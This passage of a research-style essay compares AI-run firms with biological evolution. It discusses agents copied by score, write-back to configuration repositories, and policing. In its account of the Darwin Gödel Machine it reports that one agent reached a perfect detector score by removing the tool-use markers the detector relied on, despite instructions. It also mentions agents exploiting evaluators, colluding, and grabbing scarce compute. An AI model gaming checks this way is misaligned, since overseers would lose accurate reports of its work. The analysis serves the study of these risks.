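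The language model inside the agents stayed the same throughout, and in the main experiment it was a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only the code around the model evolved, including the tools, prompts and working steps. The archive began with one simple agent that could run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The system then produced one new agent in each of 80 rounds.

A round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. Every agent gets a weight that depends on a, the share of test tasks it has solved, and n, the number of its children that can still edit code:

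weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all agents' weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no working children has a weight of 0.5. One that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost equally likely to become parents. The bookkeeping firm's manager had no rule like this, so nothing slowed template C as it took over.

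A second model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent writes the change into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. Variation here is therefore much less random than mutation in cells. The child attempts ten tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source Python programs, and attempts 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40% of these and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.

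A child enters the archive if it runs and can edit code, however low its score. About half of the children passed this check, and no agent leaves the archive once it is in. In biological terms, the ability to edit code determines whether an agent survives, and its score influences how many offspring it has. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold, since children inherit their parent's code apart from one change, differ from one another, and reproduce more if they score better.

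The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with one part removed. The best score was 39.0% when the original agent made all the changes, and 39.7% when the system always modified the best agent so far. The lowest-scoring version kept no archive and always modified its latest agent that could still edit code, whatever that agent's score. It reached only 23.0%, so accumulating changes without selecting among them barely improved the score.

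The gap between the full system and the version that always picked the best agent suggests that variation was worth preserving. The final agent's line of descent included two agents that scored worse than their parents. A firm that deleted every template that scored below its parent would have ended that line. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by a measure of a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score but excellent descendants should do better under that rule.

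Some of the improvement probably came from luck or from fitting the test too closely. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the best agent solved 38.0% of the tasks used for selection but 30.7% of the full set. The starting agent scored about 14% on both. The result was repeatable, since three runs on the Polyglot tasks averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The SWE-bench comparisons are harder to repeat because one run of the full system takes two weeks and costs about $22,000.

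Zhang and colleagues argue that the improvements carry over to other language models. Those of the SWE-bench agent clearly did, since with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by little more than one percentage point each. An AI-run firm that changes its model, as the Stockholm café did, might therefore find that some of its templates have lost their advantage.

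### Systems in which more than the agents change

Researchers who build such systems use the word "evolution" more loosely than biologists do. Zong and colleagues say an agent evolves whenever its model or its harness changes. The harness is everything around the model, such as memory, tools and prompts. They say co-evolution requires at least two parts that keep changing under pressure from each other, so agents that only exchange messages don't qualify. Neither definition requires copies or offspring. Many of the systems in the survey train one attacker against one defender. Both sides learn, but there is no population in which some members leave more successors than others.

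The survey arranges designs by how much they allow to change. The most limited designs allow only the agents and their organisation to change. SkillMAS, for instance, updates its agents' skills and restructures the team when records of past work show a mismatch. GEA treats a group of agents as the evolving unit and uses one agent's logs, failures and improvements to update the others. This sharing weakens competition inside the group, because an agent that finds a better method doesn't keep the advantage for long.

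Other designs also change the agents' surroundings, including the tasks they get and the tests they must pass. CoEvoSkills, for example, revises its checks after failures as the skills change. The most open designs let the system revise the rules of evolution. In RQGM, the survey's main example, the agents that do the work evolve together with the evaluators that judge them, and another agent uses feedback from both to guide later changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine is much less open, since its agents can't edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

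Changing the evaluator can help, because agents can learn to exploit a fixed one. But if the firm keeps the evaluators whose agents look most successful, lenient evaluators will spread. Zong and colleagues warn that higher task success can hide the fact that agents are exploiting an evaluator, and recommend that developers also test with evaluators that took no part in the process. The tax office is one such evaluator for an AI-run firm, but finding out about mistakes from it is expensive.

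### Copying the better-paid strategy

Coding benchmarks reward each agent for its own work, so they reveal little about how selection affects cooperation. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated population of 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Each assistant ran on one of three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and was instructed to be either Collective or Selfish. For each of three games, every model had already written 512 Collective and 512 Selfish strategies, first in words and then as code, so the simulation could run for thousands of generations without asking a model for each move.

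In this version of the public goods game, each player puts one unit or nothing into a pool, which the game doubles and divides equally among the players. In the collective risk game, everyone gains if at least half contribute. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource such as a forest, which recovers only if enough of them limit their harvest.

In each generation, users played four games of 20 rounds in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then compared earnings with another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. The probability of copying was 50% if both had earned the same and rose to 73% at the largest possible gap. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the players could have earned and 100% at the highest.

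| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

This experiment shows selection, because pairings of model and attitude vary, spread by copying, and spread faster if they earn more. But a user who copies another inherits only the pairing, and gets a new strategy drawn at random from it. So selection could change the proportions of the six pairings but couldn't improve any strategy.

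Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection probably sustained cooperation in the small groups, because chance fills some groups of four entirely with Collective users, and those groups do well. Their own figures make this doubtful, since the Collective shares hardly moved when each user played 16 games per generation instead of four, which should have made lucky groups matter less. Contributors also lose less in small groups. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but about 0.03 units in a group of 64, so the net loss is nearly twice as large in the bigger group.

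Without selection, the random mutations in the simulation would keep the Collective share at about 50% on average, so the 40% and 56% in the table are not far from what chance would produce. Stronger selection generally lowered the Collective share. The evidence for the damage is better in large groups, where selection pushed the share well below 50% in all three games. Several hundred agents that draw on one compute budget resemble those groups, although a firm can identify its agents and let them communicate, neither of which was possible in the simulation.

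The attitude in the prompt also did not reliably predict behaviour. In the common pool game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Google's model and about half of these had Selfish instructions, yet welfare was 91%. Google's model wrote fairly restrained strategies for this game even when its instructions were Selfish. A firm that checked its templates for selfish instructions could also miss a problem, since template C contained none.

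### Learning, imitation and interaction

Agents can drift from their intended behaviour without any copying. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents maths problems that they could solve by reasoning alone or, at a higher cost, with a coding tool. Before each test on hard problems, the agents solved some easy ones, for which they rarely needed the tool. The record of their choices and rewards went into the next prompt, while the underlying model stayed the same.

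One version of the small model Qwen3-4B was trained with rewards for both correct answers and tool use. Over five rounds, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The untrained version used the tool less at first and lost only 4.5 points of accuracy. This is learning within one agent, since no agent has successors. The habit would disappear with the instance unless write-back preserved it.

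The trained agent seems to have harmed its own interests, although Han and colleagues describe the change as a shift towards self-interested strategies. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5 units, and the tool cost 0.5 units more than reasoning alone. The fall in accuracy therefore reduced the agent's earnings by about 0.7 units per hard problem, while using the tool less saved only 0.2. The agent had carried a habit over from easy problems to hard ones. A tax agent that handled simple returns for months could likewise carry its habits over to complex ones.

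Their second experiment placed eight agents in a game about collusion. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, and if too few did, the colluders lost 20%. The others kept what they had. When four colluders were enough, 76.8% of untrained agents colluded at first, and two methods of training against collusion lowered this to 57.1% and 35.7%. All agents could then see what everyone had done and earned. Over three rounds, collusion rose when two or four colluders were enough and fell when it took six or eight, often almost to zero.

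The behaviour spread, but the same eight agents were there at the end. They may have learned what to expect from one another, which is a simpler explanation than calling their strategies a population because agents imitate success. Colluding has a positive expected return if an agent succeeds more than half the time, so one success is a good reason to try again. Training doesn't always wear off so easily. In a bargaining game between two sides, agents trained to stay on their own side rarely defected over six rounds.

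Learning plays little part in the simulations in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fixed the agents' roles, prompts and objectives and varied only the conditions of interaction, such as who could send messages to whom. In one scenario, agents competed for a small supply of cheap processor time and could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Two agents could end up tacitly putting each other first while the rest waited. In another, agents chose the easy tasks when resources were tight and left the hard ones to others. Warning the agents to behave fairly was often not enough while the rules rewarded unfair behaviour.

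These results show only that agents interact, but a firm could easily turn that interaction into selection. Suppose the manager counts finished jobs and starts more instances of the templates that finish the most. An agent that secures cheap processor time or avoids hard tasks will finish more jobs. If its template makes this behaviour more likely, it will spread through the firm. But if all the agents run from one template, the manager will only be rewarding whichever instance was ahead in the queue.

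### When the internal score departs from the firm's success

In a firm that copies agents by score, a high-scoring agent spreads much as a cancer cell spreads by dividing faster, regardless of the effect on the animal. The firm's profit affects how many copies an agent gets only to the extent that the score reflects it. But a cancer cell divides despite signals to stop, whereas the agent doesn't have to break any rule or escape any control, because the firm's own management copies it.

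Some invented prices show how far the score and the firm's success can diverge. Suppose each tax return brings the bookkeeping firm $50, and a faulty one later costs it $1,000. If 1% of the returns from templates A and B are faulty, each return is worth $40 on average, and an instance that finishes ten an hour is worth $400 an hour. An instance of template C finishes twelve an hour, but if 3% are faulty, each return is worth $20 on average, and the instance is worth $240 an hour.

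At first, with thirty instances of each template, the average instance finishes 10.7 returns an hour and is worth $347. After ten weeks of copying by score, it finishes 11.5 and is worth $279. The manager's figures have improved by 8%, while the true value of an hour's work has fallen by a fifth. For each round of faithful copying in proportion to the score, the Price equation gives

change in average value = Cov(score, value) / average score

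The covariance is calculated over the instances the firm has at the time. An imperfect score can therefore still do good, as long as the agents that score higher also tend to be worth more. For the same reason, a score that has worked well for years can fail without anyone changing it when a template like C arrives.

In one clear case, the model in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text, without running the tool. Zhang and colleagues used the system to evolve agents that didn't do this. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool, so their detector checked for those markers in the model's own text, where they showed that the model had imitated a tool call. The best possible score was 2.0.

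One agent scored 1.67 honestly, with better records of tool use and ways of removing invented results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had stopped writing the markers to the log, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector reported no invented results even though the model could still produce them. These agents had no access to the detector's code. Zhang and colleagues report that this sort of cheating was more frequent when agents did have access.

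In the main coding experiments, the researchers inspected the agents' logs and changes by hand and found no sign of cheating or malicious behaviour. But they warn that a loop of this kind could amplify misalignment from one generation to the next if its tests leave out properties such as safety. They found the fault in this case because they read the code, whereas a manager that looked only at scores would have had no reason to inspect an agent with a perfect score.

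### An experiment on both levels

None of these experiments took place in a commercial firm, and none pits selection among agents against selection among firms. The groups in the simulation by Willis and colleagues break up after each game, so no group can grow or start a new one. The Darwin Gödel Machine has one archive and no competing archives. The eight agents in Han and colleagues' experiment neither multiply nor disappear.

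A direct test would need many simulated firms, each with its own configuration repository. Managers inside each firm would copy agents according to an internal score, and the experimenters would copy firms according to profit after all later costs had come in. The experimenters could vary how many rounds of copying agents took place for each round of copying firms, and how closely the score tracked profit. Rainey's laboratory did something similar with its red and green bacteria.

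Simulated customers would make such a test affordable, but they would also be one more fixed evaluator for the agents to exploit. Real firms face actual customers and fines, but to learn from these firms, researchers would need the version histories and internal scores of many AI-run firms, including those that closed.

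## Whether a configuration repository works like a germ line

A bookkeeping firm that starts every agent instance from its configuration repository resembles an animal whose cells all derive from its parents' germ cells. The comparison is useful only if the repository also keeps the results of competition among agents out of later firms, as a germ line keeps the results of competition among body cells out of offspring. That depends mostly on what from the agents' work can be saved back to the repository.

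### From the stored template to the finished job

In Paperclip, an open-source program for managing teams of agents, a template begins as text in the store. Paperclip's *Agents* documentation recommends four instruction files for senior roles, covering the agent's job, persona, routine on waking and tools. Anyone who can edit these files can change every later instance of the agent.

A new template may need approval before it runs. According to Paperclip, an agent that needs a subordinate has to file a hire request for a person to decide on. But a skill file for Paperclip, reproduced on the site SkillsMP, mentions approval only for companies that have switched it on. Under the same file, the agent setting up the company is supposed to approve the hire of the first chief executive itself, since the user has just asked for one.

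Paperclip runs its agents in short bursts called heartbeats. In each burst, the agent reads its main instruction file, works and stops. It keeps no working memory between bursts. While it works, it changes things outside the store, such as a tax return or a file in a project folder. Sometimes such a file is also part of a template. According to Paperclip's *Skills*, when an owner imports skills from a project, the program links to the project's files instead of copying them. An agent that edits one of those files would therefore also edit the skill, without anyone opening the skill library.

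An instance can also leave notes. The standard checklist for a Paperclip chief executive includes saving lasting facts to memory before each heartbeat ends, and the agent may keep its own notes in its tools file. The same agent can use these notes in its next heartbeat, so they pass down that agent's line even if no other agent reads them.

What else survives depends on how the agent runs. In one mode, Paperclip writes new copies of the skill files for each run and deletes them afterwards, so any changes to those copies are lost. In another mode, the files stay in the agent's workspace. The record of the run may outlast the files in either mode. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Agent*, describe an open-source harness, the software around a model, and note that its records of past work can help train later models. An instance's habits could then reappear in the model that every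 template runs on, without passing through the repository.

### Three write-back designs

A firm with no write-back lets its instances read the repository but never change it. Replit, whose agent writes software, comes close to this for enterprise customers by letting only administrators create, edit or delete skills. On its cheaper plans, any member of the workspace can manage them.

Other firms might allow write-back after review. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a design in which the underlying model stays fixed and proposes a new version of the harness from the record of recent work. Before this candidate can replace the version in use, an evaluator checks that it is valid, improves current results, and still succeeds at what the old version did reliably. The last check prevents only the losses that someone has thought to test for. If the bookkeeping firm had never tested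 whether agents match receipts to entries, an edit that dropped this step could pass.

Prime Agent divides what its agents write into local entries, which belong to one session, and global entries, which remain available to later ones. This is close to the division between body cells and a germ line. But an entry becomes global on explicit request, and agents can request edits directly, so apparently an agent, unlike a mammal's skin cell, can propose that its own discoveries be passed on. Prime Agent also has a base prompt that this process cannot rewrite. This protects the prompt's text better than the agents' behaviour, because an added note could exempt regular clients' receipts from checking while the base prompt still required a tax agent to check them all.

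Under free write-back, agents can change the store without approval. Paperclip's skill library allows this by default: every agent may create, import, edit and remove skills unless the owner sets a policy against it. Both corrections and mistakes in a shared skill reach every agent that uses it. A Paperclip company can therefore require a person's approval for each new agent while letting any existing agent rewrite the procedures they all follow.

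*Continual Harness* (Karten 2026) describes a program that goes further. During a run, its agent can edit its system prompt, memories, skills (small reusable programs) and subagents (which handle specialised tasks). A separate model call, the Refiner, also rereads the record at intervals and rewrites all four without restarting the run. In the experiments, each run began with no memories from earlier ones, so what the agent learned was lost at the end. A firm that kept the files and started its next instances from them would have free write-back in full.

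The table applies some of Godfrey-Smith's scales to the three designs. He did not score AI-run firms, so the entries are this report's inferences by analogy. The table omits competition, smoothness of the fitness landscape and integration, which depend more on how a firm divides its work.

| Scale | No write-back | Write-back after review | Free write-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents: variation (V) | Low, limited to what people wrote | Moderate | High |
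| Agents: heredity of an instance's own changes (H) | None | High for accepted changes | High for anything written down |
| Agents: lasting success due to the agent's own character (S) | Low, because every instance's line soon ends | Moderate, because the reviewer also decides | Fairly high |
| Firms: resemblance between a firm and its offshoots (H) | High and lasting | High, fading as edits accumulate | High on the first day, fading fastest |
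| Firms: founding restricted to certain parts (G) | High | Moderate | Low, because any instance can contribute |
| Firms: bottleneck (B) | One copy of each template, but any number of templates | The same | The same |

Agents become more Darwinian from left to right, and firms less so, which fits Godfrey-Smith's view of de-Darwinization as a comparison between levels.

### The case for the analogy

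Suppose instance 112 finds it can finish the bakery's return faster by copying last year's figures. If the firm has no write-back, the habit ends when the firm shuts the instance down, however many returns it has completed, because the next instance starts from the stored text. Like a mutation in a gut cell, the habit can do harm while it lasts but isn't inherited. Any improvement instance 112 discovers is also lost, so only differences between whole stored configurations can persist from one firm to the next.

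The repository can also undo the results of competition between templates. After ten weeks of copying by score, the receipt-skipping template C had 68 of the firm's 90 tax instances. Suppose the owner founds a second firm from a repository that specifies thirty instances of each tax template. C starts with thirty and again reaches 68 after ten weeks. If the repository instead records the current numbers, C starts with 68 and reaches 86 in the same time.

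A firm could lock every prompt template and still pass on the results of its internal competition through the instance counts, which the manager agent changed. Storing those counts is a form of write-back. Budgets can have the same effect. According to Paperclip's documentation, the package that describes a whole company includes budgets as well as instructions. If a manager has spent months moving money to the best scorers, a new company made from the package could inherit the resulting budgets. But Paperclip advises owners to set budgets after an import, which would remove the best scorers' advantage if the owners ignored the old figures.

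A harmful change also has fewer chances to enter. In an animal, relatively few cell divisions lead to an egg. The equivalent in a firm is the number of edits proposed to the repository. Suppose each of the 300 instances proposes one edit a week, one edit in ten would harm the firm, and a reviewer wrongly accepts one harmful edit in a hundred. About 16 harmful edits would then get in every year. If only people proposed edits, at a total of three a week and with the same error rates, one would get in about every six years.

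At ten minutes each, the instances' 300 proposals would take 50 hours a week to review. A firm that wanted them all reviewed would probably give the job to another agent. If that agent ran on the same model as the agents that wrote the proposals, it might miss the same problems they did, and the error rate could be much higher than one in a hundred.

### Competition inside the repository

Selection continues in a firm even when instances are locked out, because templates and proposed edits can still compete for a place in the repository, even if people write all of them. The closest biological comparison is then with genes inside the germ line. Some DNA there consists of selfish genetic elements, which spread without helping the organism that carries them. A transposon, for example, can insert copies of itself elsewhere in the genome, and a driving gene gets into more than half of its carrier's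 eggs or sperm. A germ line doesn't protect against either, because both are already in it.

A repository holds one copy of each template, much as a genome holds genes, and the firm starts many instances from each. Three templates that prepare tax returns are like rival versions of one gene. If the firm keeps only one, it will keep whichever does best on the test it uses at the time. Proposed edits compete in a similar way for the reviewer's approval, and a short edit with a confident explanation may get it more easily than a better one that takes an hour to understand.

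Skills also compete for use. A Paperclip agent sees the name and description of every skill available to it and loads the full text only of those that seem relevant. The description normally covers when to use the skill and when not to. Deleting the guidance on when not to use it would make agents load the skill more often, whether or not it helped them. Replit warns that having too many skills, or overlapping ones, makes it harder for its agent to pick the right one. Competition for use becomes selection only if use affects which skills the firm keeps or copies, for instance because the firm deletes rarely used skills every month.

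Skills can also spread through forks, which are editable copies. Paperclip doesn't let anyone edit a skill from an outside source such as GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but it lets them fork it. It shows how many agents use the original and offers to move them all to the copy, an option that is on by default. A new version can therefore be assigned to all of the original's agents before any of them has used it. The copy keeps a label naming its source, which would help anyone tracing a fault later.

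The comparison with driving genes applies best when firms exchange templates. When Paperclip merges an agent into a company that already has one of the same name, it normally renames the incoming agent, for example from "ceo" to "ceo-2". The owner can choose to overwrite the existing agent instead. Suppose every firm merges its templates with those of another firm chosen at random once a year, and one tax template always overwrites any other, perhaps because it has a later version number. If 1% of firms have that template at the start, 92% have it after eight years, even if it adds nothing to their profits. If each template were equally likely to overwrite the other, its share would stay near 1%.

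Most genes in an animal don't spread by harming it, because they can leave its body only in an egg or sperm, which the animal has to live long enough to produce. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points out that genes still compete inside a cell for energy and for the machinery that reads them. Selection on whole cells has favoured regulation that limits this competition. Templates would be in a similar position if they could leave a firm only as part of a complete package, since they would then spread when the firm did well enough for someone to copy it. Owners remove that restraint when they share single agents and skills, so a template can become common among firms that it harms.

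### A repository that learns

The early nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought that offspring could inherit traits their parents had acquired during life. A germ line largely prevents this, but a repository with write-back is meant to pass on acquired changes. Rainey compares AI systems in general to Lamarckian inheritance, because developers keep changes that improve performance and build them into the next version. Firms that inherit acquired traits can still form a Darwinian population, since offshoots can still resemble their parents. But this inheritance makes the repository less able to stop the results of competition among agents from accumulating.

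Firms have a good reason to accept this. Karten reports a test of Continual Harness on 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with unstated rules. It scored 20.5% and cost $774, while another harness, Hermes, scored 8.3% and cost $5,674. Both ran on the same Google model. In Continual Harness, 62% of the agent's moves came from skills it had saved. Hermes also had a skill library, but only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls (0.07%) saved a skill or a memory. Instead, it kept rewriting the same useful programs.

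The comparison is only suggestive, because the two harnesses differ in other ways too. Hermes completed more levels than Continual Harness, 70 against 64, but scored lower because the benchmark penalises wasted moves. On the levels each completed, Hermes used about 15 times as many moves as a person, and Continual Harness about 1.5 times as many. Prime Agent, which includes Continual Harness, has since reached 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, so neither score is a good guide to what agents can do today. A more elaborate harness also doesn't always improve results. When Karten and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a small language model in fewer steps, the choice of harness had little effect on the final results compared with chance variation.

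Still, if write-back cuts a firm's costs by nearly that much, rivals that forbid it will struggle to match its prices. Selection between firms could then favour the design that allows the most selection among agents. This would be most likely where the savings appear at once and the faults appear later, as they do when agents skip receipts.

Continual Harness gives each memory a confidence score from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for something repeatedly confirmed. A firm might keep bad lessons out of its repository by admitting only memories scored 5. But an agent that skipped receipts on five hundred returns and never heard a complaint could reasonably give that habit a 5, because the fines come a year later. Karten acknowledges that misleading evidence can corrupt what the agent learns over long tasks, and says the Refiner needs better ways to audit it.

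The repository also differs from a germ line in when changes take effect. A mutation in an animal's egg does nothing to the animal itself, whereas an edit to a Paperclip agent's instructions takes effect at the agent's next heartbeat. The repository controls the running firm as well as any firm that comes after it. A bad edit can do harm immediately, which at least gives people a chance to notice it before they copy the firm.

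Owners can also reverse changes. Paperclip records each change to an agent's settings and lets the owner return to an earlier version, and Prime Agent keeps versions of the entries that its agents write. Animals have nothing like this. But an owner has to know which version was sound, and a year of changes is harder to undo than a single one. If agents have since written forty skills that assume no one checks receipts, restoring the original tax template will leave those skills in place, and the firm will not work as it did before.

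### Founding a new firm

A repository does not need a bottleneck to make all instances of a template uniform, because they all start from the same text. For any single template, a new firm is therefore as uniform as an animal that grows from one cell. But a package can contain several templates for the same job, and these resume competing as soon as the new firm starts.

An owner could create a bottleneck by choosing one template per job for each new firm. Suppose the bookkeeping firm founds thirty others. If each takes all three tax templates in equal numbers, the thirty firms are identical, and template C spreads in every one of them. If each takes one tax template at random, about ten firms use only C and the rest don't use it. The fines then fall on those ten, so selection between firms can remove the template. But none of the thirty could discover a better template by comparing rivals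 internally, which seems to be how Intel benefited from internal competition.

What a new firm inherits also depends on what the owner chooses to export. Paperclip's export command includes only the company's description and its agents unless the owner asks for more. A company founded from this default export would have its parent's roles and reporting lines but could lack the shared skills with instructions for the agents' jobs. The export never includes passwords. Imported agents don't run on a schedule until someone switches them on, which leaves a convenient time to inspect the whole configuration first.

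The same files can serve as a backup. If a server fails and the owner restores the company from a package, there is still one company, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. If the owner keeps the original and starts five more companies from the package, the company has reproduced. The files are the same in both cases. A repository that is never used to found another firm serves only as its own firm's memory. It may hold twenty years of improvements and make that firm very hard to beat, but it does not produce a population of firms in which some leave more successors than others.

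Rainey makes this distinction for AI systems that developers continually retrain and update. He calls their condition "persistence without descent" because they accumulate changes and can alter the course of evolution around them but don't reproduce. Like Gwern, he holds that businesses don't normally reproduce either, but he thinks AI could change that. If a company's routines, knowledge and decision structures were in portable AI systems, people could copy them into new settings and create descendant companies that resembled the original. Market competition might then favour the companies that most reliably produced such descendants. A company could be good at that without being especially good at its business, for example because it was cheap to install.

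His companies combine people and AI, and he gives no data on how often anyone copies one. The file formats are appearing, though. The draft *Agent Companies Specification* describes a company as a set of text files that any suitable program could run, and it requires no central registry. *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes a common format for single agents. It is one person's draft and has no formal standing as an Internet standard. If both formats caught on, agents could move between firms as easily as firms could be copied, which would favour competition among templates as much as evolution among firms.

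Without a registry, it may also be hard to tell which firms descend from which. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that cites Continual Harness, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and configurations. They want regulators to ask of an AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?" The five tests are the creation of new instances, lasting changes, ways of producing variation, selection pressures and access to the outside world. A single firm with free write-back could meet all five without founding another firm. Its agents would form lineages but the firm would not, so the records would have to track descent among agents and among firms separately.

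### Agents that were never free-living

One objection to the whole comparison is that an agent inside a firm never had an independent life. The cells of the first animals descended from cells that had lived and reproduced alone, so animals had some independence to suppress. An engineer wrote the agent that checks receipts as part of a firm, so on this view it has no interests of its own to give up.

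Rainey argues that biologists have concentrated on transitions in which separate lineages join, and have paid less attention to what he calls autogenic transitions, in which a lineage produces the new part itself. He thinks the origin of the parts matters less than whether reproduction and heredity come to operate at the level of the whole. If he is right, a firm could become an evolutionary individual even if none of its agents had ever existed outside a firm.

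This doesn't show that there would be any conflict to suppress. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Rainey discusses peroxisomes, small compartments where cells carry out certain chemical reactions. Peroxisomes have no DNA. Cells build them from proteins encoded by their own genes and pass them on faithfully when they divide. He concludes that peroxisomes and similar parts have no distinct evolutionary interests, so a cell needs no mechanism to manage conflict with them. Agents in a firm with no write-back look much the same. They come entirely from the repository and add nothing to it, provided that instance counts and budgets don't feed back either.

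Transmissible cancers show how a part of a body can become a lineage of its own. They have arisen from ordinary body cells in Tasmanian devils, dogs and several kinds of shellfish. The example is an imperfect reply to the objection, because body cells have distant free-living ancestors and have kept the ability to divide. But agents have general abilities too. The template that checks receipts may be narrow, yet the model it runs on can also write prompts, edit files and submit hire requests if the firm gives it the tools. Germain's argument about tumours applies here, because selection can reuse existing abilities and doesn't have to build them.

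The objection is therefore right about how agents start out, but they may still become Darwinian later. In animal evolution, cells were Darwinian before the restraints on them evolved. A firm could reverse that order. It might begin with agents that have nothing to pass on, and so nothing for its repository to suppress, then let them edit their own skills because that makes the work cheaper.

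## Policing, identical copies and team rewards

An AI-run firm that lets agents rewrite its configuration repository can't rely on it to work as a germ line. The firm can still restrain selection among its agents by having them police one another, running them all from one template, or copying whole teams instead of single agents. Each restraint has a counterpart in biology and limits what the firm can learn from competition among its agents.

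### Frank's model of mutual policing

Policing means detecting members that gain at the group's expense and punishing or removing them. It takes effort, and members who leave it to others get the same protection without the effort. In *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, Frank (1995) worked out when policing can spread despite this problem. He wanted to explain how early groups of replicating molecules withstood parasites, which took benefits from the group without contributing to it.

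In the model, each member of a group competes for the group's resources with intensity z and invests an amount a in policing. If z̄ and ā are the group's averages, a member's fitness is

[ā − ca + (1 − ā)z/z̄] × [1 − (1 − ā)z̄]

The first bracketed term is the member's share of resources. Policing protects a part ā, which the members divide equally, but each member's own policing reduces its share at a rate c. Members compete for the remaining 1 − ā, and those who compete harder than average get more of it. The second bracketed term is the group's output, which falls as members compete harder for the unprotected part.

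The outcome depends on relatedness, r, which measures how much more alike the members of a group are than individuals picked at random from the population. It is 1 for clones and close to 0 for large groups formed at random. Without policing, selection pushes the intensity of competition to z = 1 − r, which leaves an average fitness of r. If r is 0.25, z is 0.75 and average fitness is 0.25. If all members policed fully, they would have nothing left to compete for, and each would have a fitness of 1 − c, or 0.9 if c is 0.1.

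When policing is rare, it spreads if relatedness, r, is less than 1 − c. If c is 0.1, policing spreads among members with a relatedness of 0.25 but not 0.95, because members that closely related already restrain themselves so well that policing would use up more than it saves. Frank (1996) later called it surprising that low relatedness favours policing more than high relatedness does. He also found that small differences in members' resources can change who does the policing.

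Relatedness still has to be above zero for policing to spread. A member that polices bears the whole loss of fitness from doing so, so policing can spread only if members that police tend to share groups with others that do. At a relatedness of 0.01, with c still at 0.1, policing settles at about a tenth of its full level and average fitness is about 0.1. If firms constantly exchanged single agent templates, they would end up with nearly the same mixture of templates, and relatedness inside them would be close to zero.

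The owner of an AI-run firm can require policing with a line in a prompt instead of waiting for it to evolve. But the manager's copying can remove it. Suppose half the tax agents in the bookkeeping firm spend a tenth of their time checking colleagues' work, and so finish nine returns an hour instead of ten. If the manager copies agents in proportion to the returns they finish, the checkers' share falls from half to about a quarter in ten weeks.

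### Worker policing in insects

In most species of ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers often eat these eggs or attack the workers that lay them. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2012) reports in *Collective Action in the Fraternal Transitions* that in some colonies the queen and the workers eat around 98% of these eggs.

The traditional explanation relies on relatedness. If R is the relatedness among workers, a worker is more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's sons by (2R − 1)/4. When the queen has mated once, R is 0.75 and the difference is +0.125, so workers should tolerate one another's eggs. When she has mated equally with ten males, R is 0.30 and the difference is −0.1, so workers should prefer the queen's sons and destroy other workers' eggs.

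Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this on 50 species. Workers produced fewer than 10% of the males in 72% of the species, including 30 of the 43 in which relatedness alone should have favoured workers' sons. The share of males that workers produced was not significantly associated with relatedness or colony size. They conclude that policing also evolves because it makes the colony more efficient. Workers that lay eggs spend less time foraging, and a colony can end up with more male brood than it can raise. The data can't rule out a modest effect of relatedness. Hammond and Keller recorded whose sons survived, so the data also can't always distinguish policing from self-restraint.

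Policing seems to deter workers from laying eggs, as well as removing the eggs they lay. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared ten species of wasp and the honeybee, and found that fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing destroys those eggs more effectively. Laying eggs takes effort, and a worker gains nothing if her nestmates eat her eggs. Similarly, templates that game a firm's internal score would lose their advantage if gaming never brought them extra instances.

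Jonathan Birch argues that large, specialised societies may need coercion even when their members are closely related. Such societies keep many more workers than a task requires, so one worker's effort hardly affects whether the task succeeds. Suppose that success is worth 1,000 units to each worker, counting benefits to relatives, and that one more participant raises the chance of success from 99.90% to 99.91%. Taking part then gains a worker 0.1 units. If the effort uses up 1 unit, the worker does better by staying idle. If policing takes 1 unit from each idle worker, taking part becomes better by 0.1 units.

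The bookkeeping firm's three hundred instances are in a similar position. One instance that skips checking receipts barely changes the firm's risk of a fine, so a reward that depends on the whole firm's results would give that instance almost no reason to check them. The analogy fails if the firm edits a template, because the edit changes every instance built from it at once and can greatly change the firm's risk.

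### Sanctions that grow with each offence

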